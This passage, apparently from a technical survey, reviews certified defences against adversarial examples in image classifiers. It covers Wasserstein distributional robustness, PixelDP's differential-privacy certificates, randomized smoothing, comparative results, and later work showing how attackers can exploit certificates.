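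The theorem covers the whole population that the training data came from, including images nobody has collected yet, whereas a certified accuracy covers only particular test images. This advantage is limited in practice. For a network with a million weights trained on MNIST's 60,000 images, √(d/n) is about 4 before any constants, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives an average cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

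A held-out test set also supports claims about the population. Wong and Kolter's certified error was 5.82% on 10,000 MNIST images. By sampling theory, this implies a certified error of about 5.4% to 6.3% on new digits from the same source.

The bound also applies directly to the test images, where it needs no sampling-error term. It limits their average loss under any L2 attack of size √ρ. This also limits the error rate, because cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69, whenever the network misclassifies an image. If the bound were 0.2, an attacker could make the network misclassify at most 0.2/0.69, or 29%, of the images.

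But the population certificate bounds only an average, so it guarantees nothing about an individual prediction. Nine images with a worst-case loss of 0.01 each and one with a loss of 1.91 also average 0.2. In principle, a user could apply the same inequality to one image and its predicted label, and a bound below 0.69 would show that the label can't change. Sinha and colleagues mention using the bound on a particular sample, but their experiments report averages. A strict proof for one image would also require showing that the penalised loss is concave around it.

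### Experiments on points, digits and a balancing pole

The first experiment used points in a plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the circle, which left about 70% of the data in the inner class. They trained small networks with hidden layers of four and two units, using γ = 2. Robust training should push the boundary outwards, because most of the points an attacker could move across it lie inside. Their method did this evenly in all directions with ELUs, but gave a lopsided boundary with ReLUs. Ordinary training and training on fast gradient examples also gave lopsided boundaries.

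On MNIST they used a convolutional network with ELUs and a γ of about 0.37. They compared it with an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, which used the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and projected gradient descent. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Against small projected gradient descent attacks, their network made the fewest errors in both the L2 and the L-infinity norm, although all four robust networks had trained against L2 attacks.

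They also plotted the certificate against the worst average loss they could find on the test set. In the synthetic experiment, the two curves nearly met around the budget reached in training, and on MNIST the certificate also stayed above the measured loss. But the plots leave out the sampling-error term, so they don't show the full population guarantee. On MNIST, the penalised loss was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have stopped at a peak below the highest one, which would make the calculated bound too low.

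The MNIST network resisted attacks partly because its loss had much smaller gradients near the images. For a large γ, the penalised loss is roughly

ℓ(z₀) + ‖∇ℓ(z₀)‖² / (4γ)

so training on it penalises steep slopes. Small gradients were also a feature of defensive distillation, where they only hid the adversarial examples. Where the penalised loss is concave, they can't hide a worse point in this way. Outside that range, the evidence for robustness comes only from gradient attacks, none of which used more than 15 steps.

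When Sinha and colleagues roughly halved γ to train against larger attacks, the penalised loss was no longer concave for over 10% of the images. Against small test attacks, their network still did better than networks trained on L-infinity attacks, but it did worse against large ones, especially in the L-infinity norm. They describe their method as just another heuristic for attacks that large. The training guarantee also doesn't carry over to a cost based on the squared L-infinity distance, because that cost depends only on the pixel that changed most and so doesn't add curvature in every direction.

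The last experiment used reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for at most 400 steps. During training, Sinha and colleagues shifted each new state towards a lower reward, with a penalty for larger shifts. They then changed the pole's mass and length by a factor of two, and gravity by a factor of five. The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

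| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached 400 steps in the three easier environments, with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the shifted states made it explore more. These are large gains, and a change in gravity is more like a shifted distribution than a norm ball around one input. But the paper compares the robust agent only with an ordinary one and gives no certificate for either.

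### Later versions and extensions

The paper's claims narrowed between versions. A version from November 2017, titled *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, claimed in its abstract to match or outperform heuristic methods on supervised and reinforcement learning tasks. The later abstract limits this claim to imperceptible perturbations, and "Certifiable" in the title became "Certifying Some".

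The original theorems assume that the loss is smooth but do not show how smooth a given network is. In an expanded version with Riccardo Volpi as an additional author, Sinha and colleagues derived concrete smoothness bounds for neural networks. They also ran tests on larger classification problems and studied the gap between their bounds and the results of attacks.

Lee and Raginsky had given similar guarantees in 2017, but theirs required the training sample to be close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. The number of examples needed for that can grow very quickly with the number of values in each input. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the complexity of the model instead. Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) addressed it for Wasserstein methods more generally.

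*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on the average loss when an attacker perturbs each new input by at most ε. The theorem typically requires training against a larger attack, of size ε + σ. The extra σ allows for the difference between the training sample and the population, so robustness measured only on training images will tend to overstate robustness on new ones.

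*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) treats Mądry and colleagues' objective for ordinary adversarial training as a special case of the distributional one. In this case, the constraint limits the farthest distance that any mass moves, instead of the average, so the attacker cannot move one image less in order to move another further. Each image then has its own ball of the same size, and the worst average loss over nearby distributions is the average of the worst losses in those balls.

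## How far the guarantees reached, and what PixelDP changed

By February 2018, researchers could certify classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers against small attacks, but nobody had a useful certificate for large photographs. PixelDP was an attempt to supply one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) tightened PixelDP's guarantee three months before the PixelDP paper appeared at the IEEE symposium. The table lists the main certified methods of the period by date.

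| Method | Date | Norm | What the proof covers | Permitted layers and activations | Largest dataset or network | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Feb 2017 | L-infinity | One input | Fully connected, ReLU | Aircraft data, 300 units | Single inputs, sizes up to 0.1 |
| Hein and Andriushchenko | May 2017 | L2 | One image | One hidden layer with softplus; kernel methods | CIFAR-10, 1,024 units | Average radius 0.058 (MNIST, kernel method) |
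| Sinha and colleagues | Oct 2017 | L2, averaged | Average loss | Any depth, smooth activations | MNIST, convolutional | No certified accuracy |
| Wong and Kolter | Nov 2017 | L-infinity | One image | Any depth, convolutions, ReLU | SVHN, two convolutional layers | 94.18% on MNIST at 0.1; 59.33% on SVHN at 0.01 |
| Tjeng and colleagues | Nov 2017, revised later | L-infinity | One image, exactly | ReLU | CIFAR-10, 107,496 units | 95.62% on MNIST at 0.1 |
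| Raghunathan and colleagues | Jan 2018 | L-infinity | One image | One hidden layer, fully connected | MNIST, 500 units | 65% at 0.1 |
| PixelDP | Feb 2018 | L1 or L2 | One image, with high probability | Anything after the noise | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 59% at L2 size 0.09 |
| Wong and colleagues | May 2018 | L-infinity | One image | Residual networks, more activations | CIFAR-10, 107,496 units | 53.89% at 2/255 |
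| Gowal and colleagues | Oct 2018 | L-infinity | One image | Layers with an interval rule | ImageNet at 64×64, 1.8 million units | 6.13% at 1/255 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Nov 2018 | L-infinity | One image | Any depth, ReLU | MNIST, four layers | 82% at 0.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Feb 2019 | L2 | One image, with high probability | Anything | Full-size ImageNet | 49% at 0.5 |

The norms and attack sizes differ, so the last column can't be used as a ranking.

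### The claim about earlier methods

Lecuyer and colleagues objected that earlier certified defences scaled poorly with the number of pixels, the size of the network and the size of the training set. They also objected that the proofs depended on internal details such as the activation function.

Both complaints are fair for work before 9 February 2018, with some qualifications. An ImageNet photograph in PixelDP's tests has 87 times as many input values as an SVHN image, and Wong and Kolter had ruled out using their bound on such data. The product of spectral norms worked for large networks, but its radii were far too small to be useful, and CLEVER only estimates a bound. The point about training sets is the weakest, because most of these methods handle one image at a time, so a larger training set slows them down just as it slows ordinary training. The computation needed for each image made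 them impractical.

The proofs did depend on particular activation functions, as the table shows.

PixelDP's February date applies only to the idea and the smaller experiments. Lecuyer and colleagues reported tests on only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in an early version of the paper, and added the ImageNet results in a later one.

By May 2019 the complaint about small networks was partly out of date. Mirman and colleagues had trained certifiable networks with up to 100 layers, and Gowal and colleagues had certified predictions on shrunken ImageNet photographs, though only for 6% of them. Newer methods also handled more kinds of layer, but each kind needed its own rule. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only the PixelDP approach had worked as a certified defence on full-resolution ImageNet, and that the local certification methods needed either a specific architecture or extensive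 customisation. Kolter, who co-wrote that paper, had also helped develop the linear-programming method, so the criticism came partly from someone who had worked on certification methods himself.

### Noise with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. It adds random noise to a computation so that changing one record barely changes the probability of each possible result. PixelDP treats the image as the database and any perturbation up to the attack size ε as the equivalent of changing one record. The result it protects is the network's prediction.

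Let A be the randomised computation, b the privacy parameter, and delta a small allowance for exceptions (unrelated to the perturbation δ). The computation is differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ within ε of each other and any set S of outputs,

P(A(x′) ∈ S) ≤ e^b · P(A(x) ∈ S) + delta

With b = 0.1 and delta = 0, for example, the probability of any set of outputs can increase by a factor of at most about 1.105. Smaller values of b or delta give a stronger guarantee but require more noise.

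A PixelDP prediction works like this:

1. Run the image through the layers before the noise, if there are any.
2. Add random noise to every value.
3. Run the result through the rest of the network and record the class scores.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the scores.
5. Check whether any attack of size ε could change which average is highest.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the layers in step 1, which is their Lipschitz constant. If the noise goes directly on the image, the sensitivity is 1. For an L2 attack and normally distributed noise, the standard deviation is

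σ = √(2 · ln(1.25 / delta)) · sensitivity · ε / b

where b may be at most 1. With b = 1, delta = 0.05 and a sensitivity of 1, σ is about 2.54 times ε. For ε = 0.1, this means noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on every value. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise has an L2 length of about 14, 140 times the length of the attack it protects against.

PixelDP can use almost any network because of the post-processing property of differential privacy. Once a result is differentially private, further computation can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. The layers after the noise can therefore be of any type and number, and they don't have to be bounded, whereas the earlier Lipschitz methods had to bound every layer in the network.

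Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early because sensitivity is hard to bound deeper in the network. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values, doesn't seem to allow a bound. Another common step divides an image by its own contrast, so an attacker can raise the sensitivity by lowering the contrast. For L2 attacks on smaller datasets, the researchers added the noise after the first convolutional layer and used the correction step from Parseval networks to limit that layer's sensitivity. This step didn't hold the sensitivity to exactly 1, so they claimed robustness only to correspondingly smaller attacks.

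The PixelDP team lacked the resources to train a whole ImageNet classifier with noise, so they trained a separate autoencoder with a noise layer inside it and put it in front of a pretrained Inception-v3 network. The guarantee covers the combined network because differential privacy still holds after further computation on the autoencoder's output, a property called post-processing.

Other defences had already added noise at prediction time. Cohen and colleagues credit Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) with similar techniques that came without a proof. Several randomised defences had failed because attackers could average over the noise. PixelDP's guarantee applies to the model's average output over the noise, so it holds even against an attacker who can compute that average perfectly.

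### From privacy to a certificate

Let A(x) now be the random score, between 0 and 1, that one run gives to a particular class. Its average equals the integral of P(A(x) > t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The privacy condition applies at every t, and delta integrated over an interval of length 1 is still delta. Therefore

average at x′ ≤ e^b · (average at x) + delta

The condition is symmetrical, so exchanging x and x′ gives a lower limit:

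average at x′ ≥ (average at x − delta) / e^b

The label can't change if the lowest possible average for the top class is above the highest possible average for every other class. Rearranging this gives the certification condition:

top > e^(2b) · runner-up + (1 + e^b) · delta

If b = 1, delta = 0.05 and the top average is 0.9, no attack of size ε can push that average below (0.9 − 0.05) / 2.718 = 0.313.

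- If the runner-up averages 0.05, an attack can raise it to at most 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.186. This is below 0.313, so PixelDP certifies the prediction.
- If the runner-up averages 0.1, the limit is 2.718 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.322. The two ranges overlap slightly, so PixelDP doesn't certify the prediction.

The second image may still be safe, because there may be no attack that reaches both limits at once. It can also be certified against a slightly smaller attack, since reducing the attack size by 2% with the noise fixed lowers b to 0.98, and the condition then holds. Lecuyer and colleagues use this relation to find the largest attack size they can certify for each image.

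The averages so far were exact, but a real system has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. It must use a lower confidence limit for the top class and an upper one for the runner-up. In the first case, the certificate holds as long as neither estimate is off by more than about 0.041.

Suppose there are ten classes and the system makes 300 runs, each casting one vote. The top class gets 270 votes and the runner-up gets 15. Using exact binomial limits that hold for all ten classes together with 95% confidence, the lower limit for the top class is about 0.847 and the upper limit for the runner-up is about 0.092. The condition requires a top average above 0.864, so the prediction narrowly misses certification. With 1,000 runs and the same proportions, the limits are about 0.87 and 0.07. The condition then requires only 0.71, so the prediction is certified.

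(In privacy applications, repeating a computation is dangerous because each answer reveals a little more. PixelDP isn't trying to keep the pixels secret, so it can average as many runs as it likes.)

### What PixelDP achieved

More noise allows certificates for larger attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images. The columns here give the L2 attack size for which Lecuyer and colleagues set the noise.

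| Dataset | No defence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 75.9% | 51.4% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 92.9% | 81.3% | 29.8% |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 78.5% |

On ImageNet, the network with noise set for an L2 attack size of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at size 0.09, and the one set for 0.3 had 40% at 0.2. No earlier method had given a comparable guarantee for photographs of this size, but these guarantees cover only small attacks. Spread evenly over the photograph, an L2 change of 0.09 moves each value by less than a twentieth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Weng and colleagues had found adversarial examples for an undefended Inception-v3 at an average distance of about 0.6, well beyond 0.09.

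Accuracy under attack was higher. Attacks of L2 size 0.4 reduced the undefended ImageNet network to 14% accuracy, while the PixelDP network, with its noise set for attacks of size 0.1, kept over 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 0% and the PixelDP network's to 32%. These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them. Lecuyer and colleagues did adapt their attacks to the defence, including one version that averaged its gradients over 15 draws of the noise at each step.

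PixelDP can be compared directly with Wong and Kolter's released network on SVHN, where PixelDP classified 92.9% of clean images correctly and their network classified 79.6%. Their network had a certified accuracy of 59.3% at an L-infinity attack size of 0.01. PixelDP had a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an L2 attack size of 0.1, but none at 0.14 or above.

Neither certificate implies the other. An L-infinity ball of size 0.01 around an SVHN image has corners at an L2 distance of about 0.55, four times the largest radius at which that PixelDP network could certify anything. Conversely, the L-infinity certificate guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.01, a tenth of the radius at which PixelDP certified 73.2%. PixelDP also had the advantage of a much larger network, which was possible because its training required less computation.

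Under actual L2 attacks on SVHN, PixelDP did better than Wong and Kolter's network up to size 0.4. At 0.7, their network kept 53% accuracy and PixelDP kept 43%, although they had trained theirs for L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP about matched Mądry and colleagues' network against L2 attacks up to size 0.7. Against L-infinity attacks of size 0.01, it kept 69% accuracy, eight points less than theirs.

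PixelDP can also withhold predictions that fail the certification test. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues required a certified radius of at least 0.1 and attacked the images with L2 perturbations of up to 0.11. More than 98.1% of the predictions the network returned were correct, but it returned predictions for only 34–55% of the images. This could suit a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, but it would be little use in one that has to act on every image.

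### What PixelDP gave up

A PixelDP certificate holds only with high probability, 95% in the paper's tests. The proof holds exactly for the model's true average outputs, but PixelDP estimates those averages by sampling, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. More runs of the model narrow the confidence limits, and raising the confidence to 99.9% requires wider limits or more runs. The earlier certificates for individual images had no sampling error, though most of the software that computed them had rounding error.

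The final prediction is also based on a sample of runs. In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.05, suppose an attack pushed them to the worst values the bound allows, 0.313 and 0.186. The correct class would still have the higher average, but a vote over 25 runs would favour the runner-up nearly one time in five. With 300 runs, that would happen less than once in 1,000 votes.

On CIFAR-10, one run took 0.01 seconds, while the 300 runs that Lecuyer and colleagues often needed for a certificate took 0.42 seconds. Choosing a label without certifying it took about 25 runs and three times as long as one run. Splitting the runs across processors saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Adding noise increased the time for a training step only from 0.65 to 0.66 seconds.

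PixelDP gave up the most in the L-infinity norm. By Lecuyer and colleagues' conversion, an L-infinity guarantee of 0.1 on MNIST requires an L2 radius of 2.8. PixelDP's digit network set for an attack size of 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 91.6% at an L2 size of 0.19, and 65% at 0.39. Lecuyer and colleagues chose those accuracies to match the ones that Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, respectively, had reported at an L-infinity size of 0.1. (The 91.6% presumably comes from an early version of Wong and Kolter's paper, since the later one gives about 94%.) To match these results in the same norm, PixelDP would have needed radii about 15 and 7 times as large. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged the gap and called for mechanisms designed for L-infinity attacks.

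### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues showed that much of the weakness came from the privacy argument rather than the noise. They kept the voting under random noise, renamed it randomized smoothing, and dropped differential privacy from the proof. The smoothed classifier labels an image with the class that an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, is most likely to give a noisy copy of it.

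Let p₁ be the probability of the top class under noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Then no L2 change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the label. The proof is easiest with two classes, where the formula reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁):

1. An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images from x to x + δ.
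2. Consider every base classifier that gives the correct class a probability of p₁ at x. The worst of them is the one whose probability falls most when the cloud moves.
3. That classifier is linear. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and the correct class is on the side the cloud moves away from. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.
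4. Only movement towards the boundary matters, so the problem has one dimension. After the attack the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ).
5. This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The base classifier could be the worst one in step 3, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p₁, p₂ and σ alone. Improving the guarantee requires a better base classifier or more information about the existing one.

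The PixelDP example shows how loose the privacy bound was. With averages of 0.9 and 0.05, the formula gives R = (σ / 2) · (1.28 + 1.64) = 1.46σ. PixelDP certified an attack size of σ / 2.54 = 0.39σ with the same noise, about 3.7 times smaller. The best choice of delta for this image would raise that only to 0.48σ. Li and colleagues had already improved on PixelDP's bound in 2018 with an information-theoretic argument, but their radius was still smaller than the tight one.

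A Lipschitz constant also underlies this result. Levine and colleagues and Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that for any score h between 0 and 1 with average ĥ(x) under the noise, Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This gives a known limit on how fast the smoothed classifier can change, however steep the base classifier is. Earlier Lipschitz methods had to derive such a limit from the weights.

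| L2 attack size on ImageNet | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | PixelDP | 59% | 68.3% |
| 0.2 | PixelDP | 40% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | Randomized smoothing | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | Randomized smoothing | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | Randomized smoothing | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | Randomized smoothing | 12% | 44% |

The better formula accounts for only part of the improvement, because the base networks also differ and PixelDP's autoencoder was a compromise. An L2 change of 1.0 can move one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. The certified radii now reach the distances at which attacks fool ordinary ImageNet networks, but at a radius of 1.0 the certificate covers little more than a third of the images.

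Smoothing even gave the better L-infinity guarantee on ImageNet. For a 224×224 photograph, an L2 ball of radius 2.0 contains an L-infinity ball of radius about 1.3/255, so the 19% certified accuracy in the table also holds for L-infinity perturbations of that size. Gowal and colleagues had certified 6% accuracy at 1/255, on smaller versions of the photographs. Their method still gives better L-infinity guarantees on small images.

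### Results from 2025 and 2026

The argument from a worst-case classifier is still in use. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates mean for security, describes it as more effective than the derivations from differential privacy and from Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper's certificates use the same formula as Cohen and colleagues', with confidence limits in place of the exact probabilities.

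*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. Its method approximates the network as linear around the image, tracks the noise through that approximation, and fits a distribution to the class probabilities. This avoids many of the repeated runs that made PixelDP slow. The speed gain is easier to accept than the accuracy gain, because a real network isn't exactly linear and a valid certificate has to allow for the approximation's error.

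The same paper shows how PixelDP's original L1 guarantee has aged on CIFAR-10. All of these networks trained with noise:

| Type of noise and source of the bound | Certified at L1 size 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, PixelDP | 55.7% | 33.2% | 6.4% |
| Laplace, Teng and colleagues (2020) | 60.4% | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Uniform, Yang and colleagues (2020) | 69.8% | 59.4% | 29.2% |

A later bound for the same Laplace noise (a distribution with a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal) improved the results a little, and changing the type of noise improved them much more. Without noise in training, none of the three methods certified more than 13% of images at any perturbation size tested, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The theory allows any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if that classifier can recognise noisy images.

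Randomized smoothing's main competitors on ImageNet are now networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, such as Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter models. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the two as the leading approaches for L2 attacks and mentions a hybrid of them.

It also says, citing Yang and colleagues, that L-infinity guarantees converted from Gaussian smoothing are state of the art. That is plausible for ImageNet but doubtful for small images. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues certified 97.8% of digits at an L-infinity size of 0.1. To match this, a converted guarantee would need an L2 radius of 2.8 on almost every digit, which is well beyond the average distance at which attacks fool an ordinary network.

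### Attackers who ignore the norm

Every certificate for a single image assumes a limit on the attacker, usually on the size of the change in some norm. Real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit and can, for example, put a sticker on a road sign even if the change is large in L2 or L-infinity. Lecuyer and colleagues excluded such attacks from the scope of their paper.

The usual argument for norm balls is that they are a minimum requirement. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign can often make small changes too, and a classifier that fails under invisible changes can't be trusted with visible ones. This is a good reason to want the certificates, but a proof that covers changes up to L2 size 0.5 doesn't show whether the classifier can withstand a sticker.

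A proof can also cover sets of changes that aren't defined by a norm. AI2 had proved that a network would give a digit the same label however selected pixels were brightened. PixelDP could limit its protection to the parts of an input that an attacker can reach, which would reduce the sensitivity and therefore the noise. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of perturbations. In some applications a norm is a sensible measure of the attacker's effort, as when each keyword added to a PDF file counts as one unit of L1 distance. All of these guarantees require someone to describe in advance what the attacker might do.

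### Certificates for wrong labels

A wrong label can be as stable as a correct one, and an attacker can exploit this. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in the usual norms but hard for a person to notice. The certified classifier gives the altered image a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius, so anyone who treats the radius as a measure of confidence would trust the wrong label.

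The paper notes that this doesn't invalidate the certificates. If the altered image has a wrong label and a certified radius of r, every image within r of it gets the same wrong label. The original image got the correct label, so it must be at least r away. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, a system that accepts only predictions with a certified radius above 0.5 therefore forces the attacker to change the image by more than 0.5, but it doesn't protect against an attacker willing to make a change that large.

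*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the related criticism that users unfamiliar with these limits may get a false sense of security. It also shows that attackers can use the certificates. A certificate around the original image gives the minimum distance at which an attacker needs to search. Once the attacker has found an adversarial example, a certificate around it shows how far it can move back towards the original while remaining adversarial. In the paper's tests, an attack that used certificates found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

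Keeping the radius secret would hinder only attackers who can't run the model, since a white-box attacker can compute the certificate. The attack can't produce an adversarial example inside a valid certified radius, but it makes the search outside that radius more efficient. A certificate that covers only small perturbations may therefore help an attacker more than it restricts one.
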